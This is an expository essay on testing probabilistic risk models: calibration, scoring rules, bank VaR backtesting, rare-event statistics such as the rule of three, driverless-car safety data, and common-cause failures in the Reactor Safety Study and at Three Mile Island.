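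Gneiting and colleagues also show how little a standard calibration check can detect when the forecast is a whole distribution, such as one for tomorrow's temperature. The check records where each outcome falls in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and four forecasters. The first knew the true distribution each time, and the second always gave the long-run distribution. The third added a random distortion to the truth, and the fourth assigned each forecast to one of three biased students. All four passed the check because the errors cancelled out over the record.

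Splitting the record into groups can reveal errors that cancel out overall. Suppose the owner of many tanks runs 1,000 drills, with the valve and alarm set to respond at a harmless pressure. The valve sticks in 10 drills and the operator fails to open the vent in 100, which matches the model's 1% and 10%. But if the tanks have the dead-sensor wiring, the operator fails in all 10 drills in which the valve sticks. The model's 10% for the operator is calibrated over the whole record but too low by a factor of ten in the only drills that resemble an accident, and this error shows up only if someone thinks to look at those drills separately.

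### Scoring rules

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For a stated chance of rain $q$, the score is $\ln q$ if it rains and $\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. In the example above, the forecaster who checks the charts averages −0.33 and the one who always says 30% averages −0.61.

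The logarithmic score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is $p$ and states $q$, the expected score is

$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = p$, where the expected score is highest. Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome would instead reward exaggeration. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain would expect a score of 0.58 from saying 70% and 0.70 from saying 100%.

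Proper scores differ in how they treat rare events. The quadratic score is the negative of the squared error. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1 chance in 100 scores −0.98, and one who gave it 1 in a million scores almost exactly −1. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −13.8. Risk analysts have good reason to prefer the logarithmic score, since they often need to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in a million. Its drawback is that a single event that was given a very low probability can dominate the average.

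*Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) recommends proper scores because they assess calibration and sharpness together. But a score only ranks the forecasters or models being compared, and the best of them may still be inadequate. For example, an average score of −0.33 is excellent for some kinds of weather and poor for others.

### Predictive checks

A predictive check tests a model without comparing it to another model. The analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one, and chooses a feature to compare. If the simulations almost never produce the value found in the real data, the model is missing something. The statisticians George Box, Donald Rubin and Andrew Gelman developed checks of this kind for Bayesian models. In Rubin and Gelman's version, the analyst draws new parameter values from their probability distribution before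 each simulation, so the comparison allows for uncertainty about them.

In simulations of the 1,000 drills, the independence model produces an average of one drill in which both the valve and the operator fail. About 8% of the simulations contain three or more such drills, and fewer than one in a million contain ten. The real record contains ten, so the model fails the check.

Passing a check means only that the model reproduces the chosen feature. A useful feature matters for the risk and wasn't already fixed by the fitting. If the analyst had compared the number of stuck valves, the simulations would have matched the real data almost automatically, because the analyst had used that number to fit the model.

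### Why a forecaster's confidence is not evidence

Dawid's 1982 paper is best known for a theorem about forecasters who are *coherent*, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability theory. Each day the forecaster states a chance of rain for tomorrow, knowing how all the earlier forecasts turned out. Select any set of days, using only information available before each day's outcome. Among the first $k$ days, let $p_k$ be the share of selected days on which it rained and $\pi_k$ the average forecast for them. If $\Pi$ is the forecaster's own probability distribution and the selection never runs out of days, then

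$$\Pi\,(p_k - \pi_k \to 0) = 1$$

A coherent forecaster is certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. Each forecast already uses everything the forecaster knows, so they expect tomorrow's error to be zero on average, and errors with that property average out over time.

This certainty is not evidence of actual calibration, because the probability of 1 comes from the same distribution that is in question. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. These beliefs are coherent, so by the theorem this person expects to be perfectly calibrated, but one of their forecasts will probably be wrong within days.

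Dawid found the result troubling. Suppose 80% of maximum temperatures turn out higher than the forecaster's medians. Anyone else would conclude that the forecasts tend to be too low. But the forecaster knew about the earlier misses when making each later forecast, so adjusting the forecasts afterwards would mean assigning two probabilities to one event on the same information. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own distribution like statistical software, and modify or replace it when it clearly conflicts with the data. He admitted that this is incoherent and may not improve the forecasts.

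Kadane objected that no finite run of misses determines a long-run frequency, and that a complete distribution already includes the forecaster's response to every possible run. He also said that no person could write down such a distribution, which I think weakens his objection. A real forecaster's model omits many possibilities, so a long run of misses can always reveal something it left out.

Dawid had wondered whether some distribution might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can be. For any coherent forecaster, he described a possible world in which the frequencies differ from the forecasts, such as one where it rains on 80% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration therefore has to be tested against outcomes, because a model's internal logic cannot guarantee it.

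### Backtesting banks' risk models

Large banks use models to estimate how much their trading could lose, and they test the models' stated probabilities against outcomes on a large scale. A one-day 99% *value-at-risk* (VaR) is the loss that, according to the model, the bank has a 1% chance of exceeding on the next trading day. A day with a larger loss counts as an exceedance, or "exception". *Backtesting* compares the number of exceptions with the number the model implies.

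The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced its test in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct 99% model has 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four put the bank in the green zone, with no penalty. Five to nine put it in the amber zone (originally yellow), where the supervisor normally requires more capital, and ten or more put it in the red zone. If the days are independent and the true exceedance rate is $q$, the probability of a green result is

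$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k} q^k (1-q)^{250-k}$$

A correct model has an 89.2% probability of reaching green. With $q$ = 0.02, twice the stated rate, the probability is 43.9%. The figures below come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The last column applies to a separate limit for individual trading desks.

| True exceedance rate | Average exceptions in 250 days | Chance of 4 or fewer | Chance of 12 or fewer |
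|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 96.0% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% | 79.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 51.8% |

A green year is therefore weak evidence that a model is correct. If a supervisor initially considers the correct model and the 2% model equally likely, one green result raises the probability of the correct model from 50% to only 67%. A stricter cutoff would catch more incorrect models but also reject more correct ones, and rejecting every model with at least one exception would reject 92% of correct models. The Basel Committee uses three zones instead of a pass mark because no single cutoff keeps both error rates low.

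The test also counts a loss ten times the VaR figure the same as one slightly above it. The calculation assumes that an exception is equally likely whether or not one occurred the day before, which turned out to be badly wrong in practice.

### What happened in 2007–2009 and 2020

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examines the records of five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had exceedance rates that did not differ significantly from 1%, so their models passed the simplest test of calibration. But almost all of the exceedances came after June 2007, and they came in clusters. There were almost none before the crisis because the banks' VaR figures were roughly twice as large as their actual results called for. During the crisis, every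 bank's rate was significantly above 1%.

These models behaved somewhat like the forecaster who says 30% every day. They based their estimates on one to five years of market history, about three on average, so the estimates rose only slowly when markets became more volatile. O'Brien and Szerszen compared them with GARCH models, which estimate tomorrow's volatility from recent swings, giving the latest days the most weight. The GARCH models also had too many exceptions in the crisis, but they had fewer than the banks' models, and the exceptions did not cluster. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, likewise found that simple GARCH models easily outperformed the internal models of seven large international banks.

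In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, many banks had exceptions at the same time. The Federal Reserve (2021) found that many market prices were far more volatile than in 2008, and that other standard VaR models would have produced a similar number of exceptions. This suggests that the failure was not specific to the banks' own models. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) found that exceptions in the previous ten business days helped predict new ones, and that this pattern grew stronger in the crisis.

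Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* that the usual penalties would have raised capital requirements further in the middle of the crash, so regulators used their discretion to prevent this. The consultancy Zanders reports in *Challenges with VaR models in a turbulent market* that the Federal Reserve excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March. There was a reasonable case for excluding them, since one shock had caused many of the exceptions, but it also removed from the count the days that were most informative about how the models perform in a crisis.

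If their 99% models were correct, 36 banks would together average about 22 exceptions a quarter. According to *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* (2025), about three dozen US banks together had between 10 and 30 exceptions a quarter from late 2021 to early 2023, after never exceeding seven a quarter since the spring of 2020. The article treats the higher counts as a sign that some models were inadequate, but many of those counts were closer to 22 than the earlier ones were.

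### The current standard

The January 2023 version of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* keeps the three zones. It binds banks only where national regulators adopt it. Banks must now count exceptions twice, once using actual profits and losses and once using the result they would have had if their positions had not changed since the previous evening, and the larger count applies. The second count prevents gains from trades during the day from hiding a loss on the positions the model covers. Banks must also exclude fees and commissions from both results, so that fee income can't hide a loss.

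Each trading desk is also tested separately. A desk loses the right to use its model for capital requirements if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The first limit is very lenient, because a model with three times the stated exceedance rate would stay within it 96% of the time (last column of the table).

A newer test checks whether the model leaves out anything important. For 250 days, the bank feeds actual market movements into the desk's risk model and compares the resulting profits and losses with those from its full pricing system. If the two series differ too much, the risk model is probably missing something that affects the desk's results, such as a particular interest rate. The test can reveal an omission on ordinary days, before the omission causes an exception, but only if the pricing system includes the missing factor.

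### Learning when every candidate is wrong

Banks could respond to poor results by updating a model with each new day's data. Dawid notes that if the true model is among the candidates, then under fairly weak conditions Bayesian learning concentrates probability on it and the forecasts become calibrated.

Otherwise the outcome depends on the logarithmic score. Suppose models $A$ and $B$ have average scores $\bar S_A$ and $\bar S_B$ over $n$ observations. Bayes' rule gives

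$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \, e^{\,n(\bar S_A - \bar S_B)}$$

As $n$ grows, a small difference in average score is enough to make the learner almost certain of the candidate with the best average, even if every candidate is false. For instance, a learner who considers only models in which each day's rain is independent will settle on the long-run frequency. If wet days tend to follow wet days, this learner makes the same mistake as the forecaster who says 30% every day. Dawid points out that a simple calibration check would miss this mistake, but checking only the days after rain would expose it.

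The average score depends mostly on ordinary days, so a theory that gives badly wrong risk estimates can still score well. Suppose the tank has the dead-sensor wiring, and an analyst considers two theories. Theory $A$ has the right frequency of overpressure, a 10% chance each year, but assumes that the valve and operator fail independently. Theory $B$ has the right wiring but puts the chance of overpressure at 20%. $A$ gives a rupture rate ten times too low, and $B$ gives one twice too high, so $B$ is much safer to rely on. But $B$'s error lowers its score by about 0.037 points a year on average, while $A$'s lowers its score by only about 0.002, because the wiring matters only when the valve sticks. After 300 tank-years, the data typically favour $A$ by about 30,000 to 1. A theory with both facts right would score better than either, but the analyst isn't considering one.

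The same thing happens when an analyst fits a normal curve to data with heavy tails. Suppose a bank's daily results follow Student's $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution. A learner restricted to normal curves converges to the one with the best average score, which has the same mean and standard deviation as the data.

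| Loss on one day | Probability under the fitted normal curve | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1.64 standard deviations | 5% | 4.0% |
| Over 2.33 standard deviations | 1% | 1.5% |
| Over 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 950 |

The fitted curve slightly overstates the risk of moderate losses but understates the risk of a five-standard-deviation loss by a factor of about 3,700. With 250 trading days a year, such a loss happens about once every four years, while the model implies once every 14,000 years. More data would make the estimated standard deviation more precise without correcting the tail, much as extra measurements did for O'Hagan's simple machine. The Basel test would usually miss the problem, since it would put this model in the green zone in about two years out of three.

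A predictive check on the largest loss would do much better. 1,000 days of real results have about a 65% chance of including at least one loss beyond five standard deviations, but only about 3 in 10,000 simulations from the fitted normal curve contain one. The check works only if the analyst chooses the largest loss as the feature and the record is long enough to include a bad day.

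## Events too rare to count

A bank can test its 99% model every year because a correct model produces two or three exceptions a year. The pressure tank model implies one rupture in 10,000 years, so the tank's owner will almost certainly have none to count. A record without ruptures still provides some evidence about the rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has gone through $n$ independent trials without failing, and that it fails with probability $p$ in each trial. The probability of that clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

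$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $p$ were any higher, the chance of seeing no events would have been less than 5%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It also works for rates over time, so supporting a rate of at most 1 rupture per 10,000 tank-years takes about 30,000 tank-years without a rupture. If there has been one rupture, it takes about 47,000 tank-years.

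An owner with 1,000 identical tanks could collect 30,000 comparable tank-years in 30 years, but only if nothing relevant changed in that time. If the owner fits new valves after ten years, the earlier records are little help in estimating how often the new valves stick. Watching 30,000 new tanks for one year also gives 30,000 tank-years, but it gives no evidence about corrosion, because none of the tanks is more than a year old.

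A tank that only just meets its target will usually fail this test. If its true rupture rate is 1 in 10,000 years, there is a 95% chance of at least one rupture in 30,000 tank-years. For a 90% chance of no ruptures, the true rate would have to be as low as about 1 in 285,000 years.

Finding a large error in a model takes much less data than confirming its headline figure. With the dead-sensor wiring, the tank ruptures once in 1,000 years, and 3,000 tank-years without a rupture, which a medium-sized fleet can accumulate, would be enough to reject that rate.

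### Software that must almost never fail

A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one "catastrophic failure condition" in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The requirement excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini consider such exemptions unreasonable wherever engineers otherwise quantify risk.

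Testing can't show that software meets a target like a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates that one copy of a system with that failure rate would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

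Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result with Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees the system run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure. An observer who needs to believe the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe this before the test begins. That belief has to come from a source other than the test, such as a model of the system.

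Fixing bugs during the test helps less and less. In one data set from Littlewood and Strigini, a command and control system's average time between failures grew less than fourfold while its total running time in testing grew nearly twelvefold. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining bugs are mostly ones that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

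Testers can run some systems through their working life faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate how long testers would wait on average for the first failure if each test took a tenth of a second. The wait is 1.14 million years for a program that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives a single input a month. Flight control software receives about ten inputs a second, so this approach doesn't help in testing it.

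Bench testing does help with the tank's relief valve, which has to act only about once a decade. The 300 demands needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 100 would take 3,000 tank-years in service, but a technician could produce them on a test bench in a few days. The result applies to the installed valve only if the bench reproduces the cold, dirt and wear that make valves stick.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability through statistical testing, but still recommends such testing for the most critical software.

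Airliners fly with such software because regulators accept other evidence, mainly code reviews, automated analysis of the code and ordinary testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the software against its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to flaws in the requirements and in the hazard analysis behind them. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. More hours of testing against the same requirements would probably not have exposed this omission.

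### Miles without a driver

Driverless cars have a much less demanding target, because human drivers kill people far more often than airliner software does. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to show with 95% confidence that they have a lower death rate.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (human rate 77 per 100 million miles) |
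|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row comes from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

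*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without that distribution. It matters little for a 20% improvement, where the fleet would have dozens of deaths, but a great deal for large improvements. If driverless cars were 80% safer, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give only 177 million miles. Human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance, so even a fleet with no deaths would not show a statistically significant improvement. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles.

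Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several US cities by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same five metropolitan areas. By its figures, the taxis had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, or about 180 where human drivers would have had about 1,020. They had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about 3 instead of 58. Allowing for chance in a count of 3, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

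These figures are Waymo's own, but the company publishes the underlying data, and others have found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of the driverless miles, and its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The count of serious crashes is less certain than the count of injuries, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms how bad the injury was. If Waymo can't get the report in time, it marks the case as unknown, so some serious crashes may be missing.

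Waymo called the data "unequivocal" when it announced the results in September 2026. That is fair for injuries, compared with the average driver on the streets it serves. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. The human figures exclude freeways, and the five areas get very little snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

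The record doesn't yet support a separate claim about deaths. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving these cars, the upper bound from the rule of three would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the national rate for human drivers in 2013. With one death, the bound would be 1.75. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, since it covers motorcycles, trucks and every kind of road.

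Waymo keeps releasing new software, so the older miles are evidence about the current version only if the updates didn't make the cars less safe. The cars also share software, so a single flaw or cyberattack could affect many of them on the same day. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so applying it to earlier miles would reveal little about this risk.

Kalra and Paddock were right that test driving would not provide enough miles in time to justify putting the cars on the road. Waymo collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers, which was possible because a car crash harms only a few people at a time. Nobody could responsibly collect evidence about reactor meltdowns this way.

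### Calculating from events that are common enough to count

An engineer who cannot wait for ruptures can multiply the failure rates of the tank's parts. Under the rule of three, it takes 300 demands without a failure to support a rate of 1 in 100 for the valve, and 30 to support 1 in 10 for the operator. Testing the two together would take 3,000 to support a joint rate of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the separate rates therefore takes about nine-tenths fewer tests, but it assumes that the valve and the operator fail independently.

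Butler and Finelli show how much can depend on assuming that failures are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the computer uses the majority output, and each version fails once in a million runs. At one run a second, the system's failure probability is about 1 in 100 million per hour if the versions fail independently. If they don't, the same three failure rates allow anything from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

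Testing for independence can fail because coincident failures may also be too rare to count. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably produce no coincident failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

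Simulation offers another shortcut, which statisticians call *importance sampling*. The analyst makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If the model gives scenario $x$ the probability $p(x)$ and the simulation draws it with probability $q(x)$, each accident counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of an accident:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ is an accident}] \, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

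For the tank, the analyst can simulate overpressure events in which the valve and the operator each fail half the time. A quarter of the runs then end in rupture, and each rupture counts as

$$\frac{0.01}{0.5} \times \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.004$$

The estimate averages $0.25 \times 0.004 = 0.001$ ruptures per overpressure event, which matches the model's figure. A standard error of 10% takes about 300 runs, compared with about 100,000 for ordinary simulation.

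The method saves computation, but its weights are calculated from the model's own probabilities. If the real tank has the dead-sensor wiring and the model doesn't, the simulation will quickly give a precise rupture rate that is ten times too low. The analyst also has to know which situations are dangerous, because if the simulation makes an important path to rupture rarer, most sets of runs will miss that path and the estimate will usually be too low.

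Multiplying rates and importance sampling both calculate a consequence of the model, so neither tests it. Importance sampling can partly test the model if it uses real equipment, as in the owner's 1,000 drills, which provide as many demands as 10,000 tank-years. Only the frequency of overpressure would still come from the model. A developer can similarly test driving software by feeding it dangerous traffic situations, though the result depends on whether the simulated traffic matches reality.

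### Near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, and they happen in the real system. If the analyst knows what fraction of dangerous events end in an accident, counting near misses gives an estimate of the accident rate. In the tank model, the operator saves the tank nine times for every rupture, so nine saves in 10,000 tank-years would suggest a rupture rate of about one per 10,000 tank-years.

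This works only if near misses and accidents have the same causes in the expected proportions. With the dead-sensor wiring, the operator never saves the tank, because the alarm is silent whenever the valve sticks. In 10,000 years, the tank would have about ten ruptures and no near misses of this kind. An owner who judged safety by near misses alone would think the more dangerous tank was safer.

Injury crashes are precursors of this kind for traffic deaths. US drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death, and Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would mean an 82% reduction in deaths only if that ratio were the same for its cars. But its cars have a different mix of crashes. They had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Rear-end collisions therefore make up about half of their injury crashes, compared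 with about a sixth for human drivers. Rear-end collisions on city streets are seldom fatal, so deaths have probably fallen by more than 82%. This inference relies on how people die in ordinary crashes, however, and wouldn't account for a new kind of failure that causes deaths but not minor injuries.

An analyst can test a model by using it to predict the number of near misses in advance, then comparing the prediction with the count. If the model predicted nine near misses in 10,000 tank-years and the analyst found none, that would be strong evidence that the model was wrong. Using the model's own ratio of accidents to near misses to convert the count into an accident rate doesn't test that ratio.

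### Balanced rocks

For some natural hazards, the landscape contains a much longer record than people have kept. Earthquake hazard models estimate how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. Instrument records cover only about a century, which is too short to check a rate of once in several thousand years. Scientists can also use boulders balanced precariously on a narrow base. If such a boulder is still standing, the ground has not shaken hard enough to topple it since it became precarious.

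Suppose a rock has been precarious for 10,000 years, and a hazard model implies that shaking strong enough to topple it occurs once in 1,000 years. If earthquakes arrive independently at that rate, the probability that the rock would still be standing is

$$e^{-10{,}000/1{,}000} = e^{-10} \approx 0.000045$$

or about 1 in 22,000. By the rule of three, the rock also supports an upper bound of about once in 3,300 years for shaking of that strength. It has in effect completed a 10,000-year test without a failure.

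This does test the model, because the rock wasn't used to build it and could have been inconsistent with it. The test still relies on other estimates. Geologists have to estimate when erosion left the rock in its present position, which may be long after the rock formed. If it has been precarious for only 1,000 years, the same hazard model gives it a 37% chance of surviving, and we learn very little from its survival. Engineers also have to estimate how much shaking would topple the rock, and if they are wrong, the test applies to a different level of shaking.

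Selection can also mislead, because geologists can only study the rocks that are still standing. If the rocks in an area varied in stability, the survivors tend to be the more stable ones, and assuming that their stability is typical would make past earthquakes look weaker than they were. Measuring the stability of each surviving rock reduces this problem. Rocks at the same site are also not independent tests, because they have been through the same earthquakes.

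The tank's closest equivalent is an old burst disc. If a disc set to burst at the tank's safe limit is intact after 30 years, the pressure has never exceeded that limit, even if nobody kept records. The model predicts overpressure once a decade, so if it is right, the disc had about a 5% chance of surviving. An intact disc is therefore some evidence that the model overstates how often overpressure occurs, but it doesn't show how the valve and the operator would respond.

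## What the model leaves out

A model's *completeness* is the extent to which it contains all the scenarios that contribute to the risk. The tank model leaves out corrosion, so it has no corrosion rate for evidence to correct, whereas an old burst disc can show that its overpressure rate is wrong. Each missing path to rupture makes the calculated rupture rate too low. Other omissions make it too high, such as leaving out a technician who would notice the trouble and shut off the pump.

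### Known gaps and unknown ones

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes contributors to risk that analysts knowingly leave out from those that nobody has recognised. Analysts may omit accidents during shutdown because nobody has modelled them for the plant being studied, or fires started by earthquakes because they expect such fires to add little risk. They typically omit the effects of ageing and of how the owner manages the plant, partly because analysts don't agree on how to model these effects.

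An analyst can often estimate the most that a known omission could change the result. Suppose the tank model leaves out fires, and site records suggest that a fire reaches the tank at most once in 50,000 years. If every such fire burst the tank, the rupture rate would rise from 0.0001 to at most 0.00012 a year. The owner can leave fires out of the model and add 20% to the rupture rate it gives.

Analysts can't look up scenarios that nobody has thought of. For these, Drouin and colleagues rely on other measures, such as safety margins. A thicker tank wall gives some protection against corrosion even if the designer never considered it, although the designer can't say how much risk it removes. Other scenarios are unknown only to the analyst. A welder who has seen rust inside similar tanks could point out the corrosion risk in a five-minute conversation.

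### One cause, several failures

The scenarios that analysts miss often involve a single cause that defeats several safeguards. Suppose the tank's relief valve and alarm share a power supply, which fails in 2 of every 1,000 overpressure events. The valve then stays shut, the operator hears nothing, and the tank ruptures. Ignoring a tiny overlap, the rupture rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.002 = 0.0003 \text{ a year}$$

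or about once in 3,300 years, which is three times the model's figure.

Maintenance records would barely reveal the problem. The valve would fail in 1.2% of demands instead of 1%, and it would take about 10,000 demands to tell those rates apart with any confidence. Drills wouldn't reveal it if technicians always ran them with the power on.

Shared causes also limit how much backup equipment reduces risk. If the owner adds a second valve on the same power supply, the rupture rate in a model that omits power failures falls a hundredfold, to one in a million years. The real rate falls by only a third, to about one in 5,000 years, because a power failure disables both valves. Risk analysts call these events *common-cause failures*, and they were central to the dispute over the first large risk study of nuclear reactors.

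### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used event trees and fault trees to estimate that cores in US nuclear power plants would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Those plants had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, this record could only show that the rate was below about once in 67 reactor-years, a limit some 300 times higher than the estimate. Confidence that melts were as rare as the study estimated therefore had to come almost entirely from the model.

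The team accepted that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total. They argued partly that a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and that they knew which physical processes could melt it. This reasoning is a good way to narrow down how an accident can end, but it helps much less with how one can begin.

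In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method of event trees and fault trees but criticised many of the calculations. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five in each direction, was too small.

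Their most striking example concerns the control rods that stop a reactor's chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail, when a single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the answer is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables all three, it is 1 in a million. The team treated these as lower and upper limits and took the geometric mean:

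$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this method "boggles the mind". The lower limit was absurdly low, and nothing justified placing the answer midway between the lower and upper limits on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the two limits would have given about 1 in 2 million, some 500 times higher than that answer. They suggested that analysts in this position should report limits instead of a single number.

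A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already shown that a shared cause could disable several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. It broke out in March 1975, seven months before the study's final version appeared. Some cables ran closer together than the rules allowed. The staff saved the reactor by improvising, at one stage using a pump not intended for the purpose. Yet the study did not present fire as an important way for accidents to start.

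The team did analyse the fire in an appendix, where they treated the failure of the last four pressure-relief valves, after five and a half hours, as random. They calculated a 63% probability that the valves would have failed sooner. In fact the valves failed because the shared reservoir of compressed air that powered them had run out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol would have about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next tank.

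The reviewers thought that event trees and fault trees could not be complete in a mathematical sense. Analysts need instead to show that the omitted scenarios add little to the risk, and the reviewers disagreed about whether they could. Some thought unidentified accidents would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, because nobody had found an important new one in the three years since the study was published. Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complicated as a nuclear plant. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, was more confident than any of them. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's figures were at worst too low by a factor of less than four, and were probably too high.

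In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, according to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power. An official quoted in the NRC's history of the episode recalled a "chilling effect" on staff who used such methods.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

About ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators had stopped, and a relief valve opened as it should but stuck open, draining coolant from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water.

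The accident at Three Mile Island partly vindicated the Reactor Safety Study. The study had found that small leaks, minor disturbances and human error contributed much of the risk, and all three played a part in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had noted this finding and complained that the NRC wasn't acting on it. The study had also predicted that a typical core melt would kill nobody outside the plant in the short term, as was the case here. But the operators had made the accident worse by doing something wrong, which is much harder to include in an event tree than failing to do something right. Lewis and colleagues had listed this possibility. They also suspected that the study underestimated how much operators would help, and they saw no easy way to weigh the two effects.

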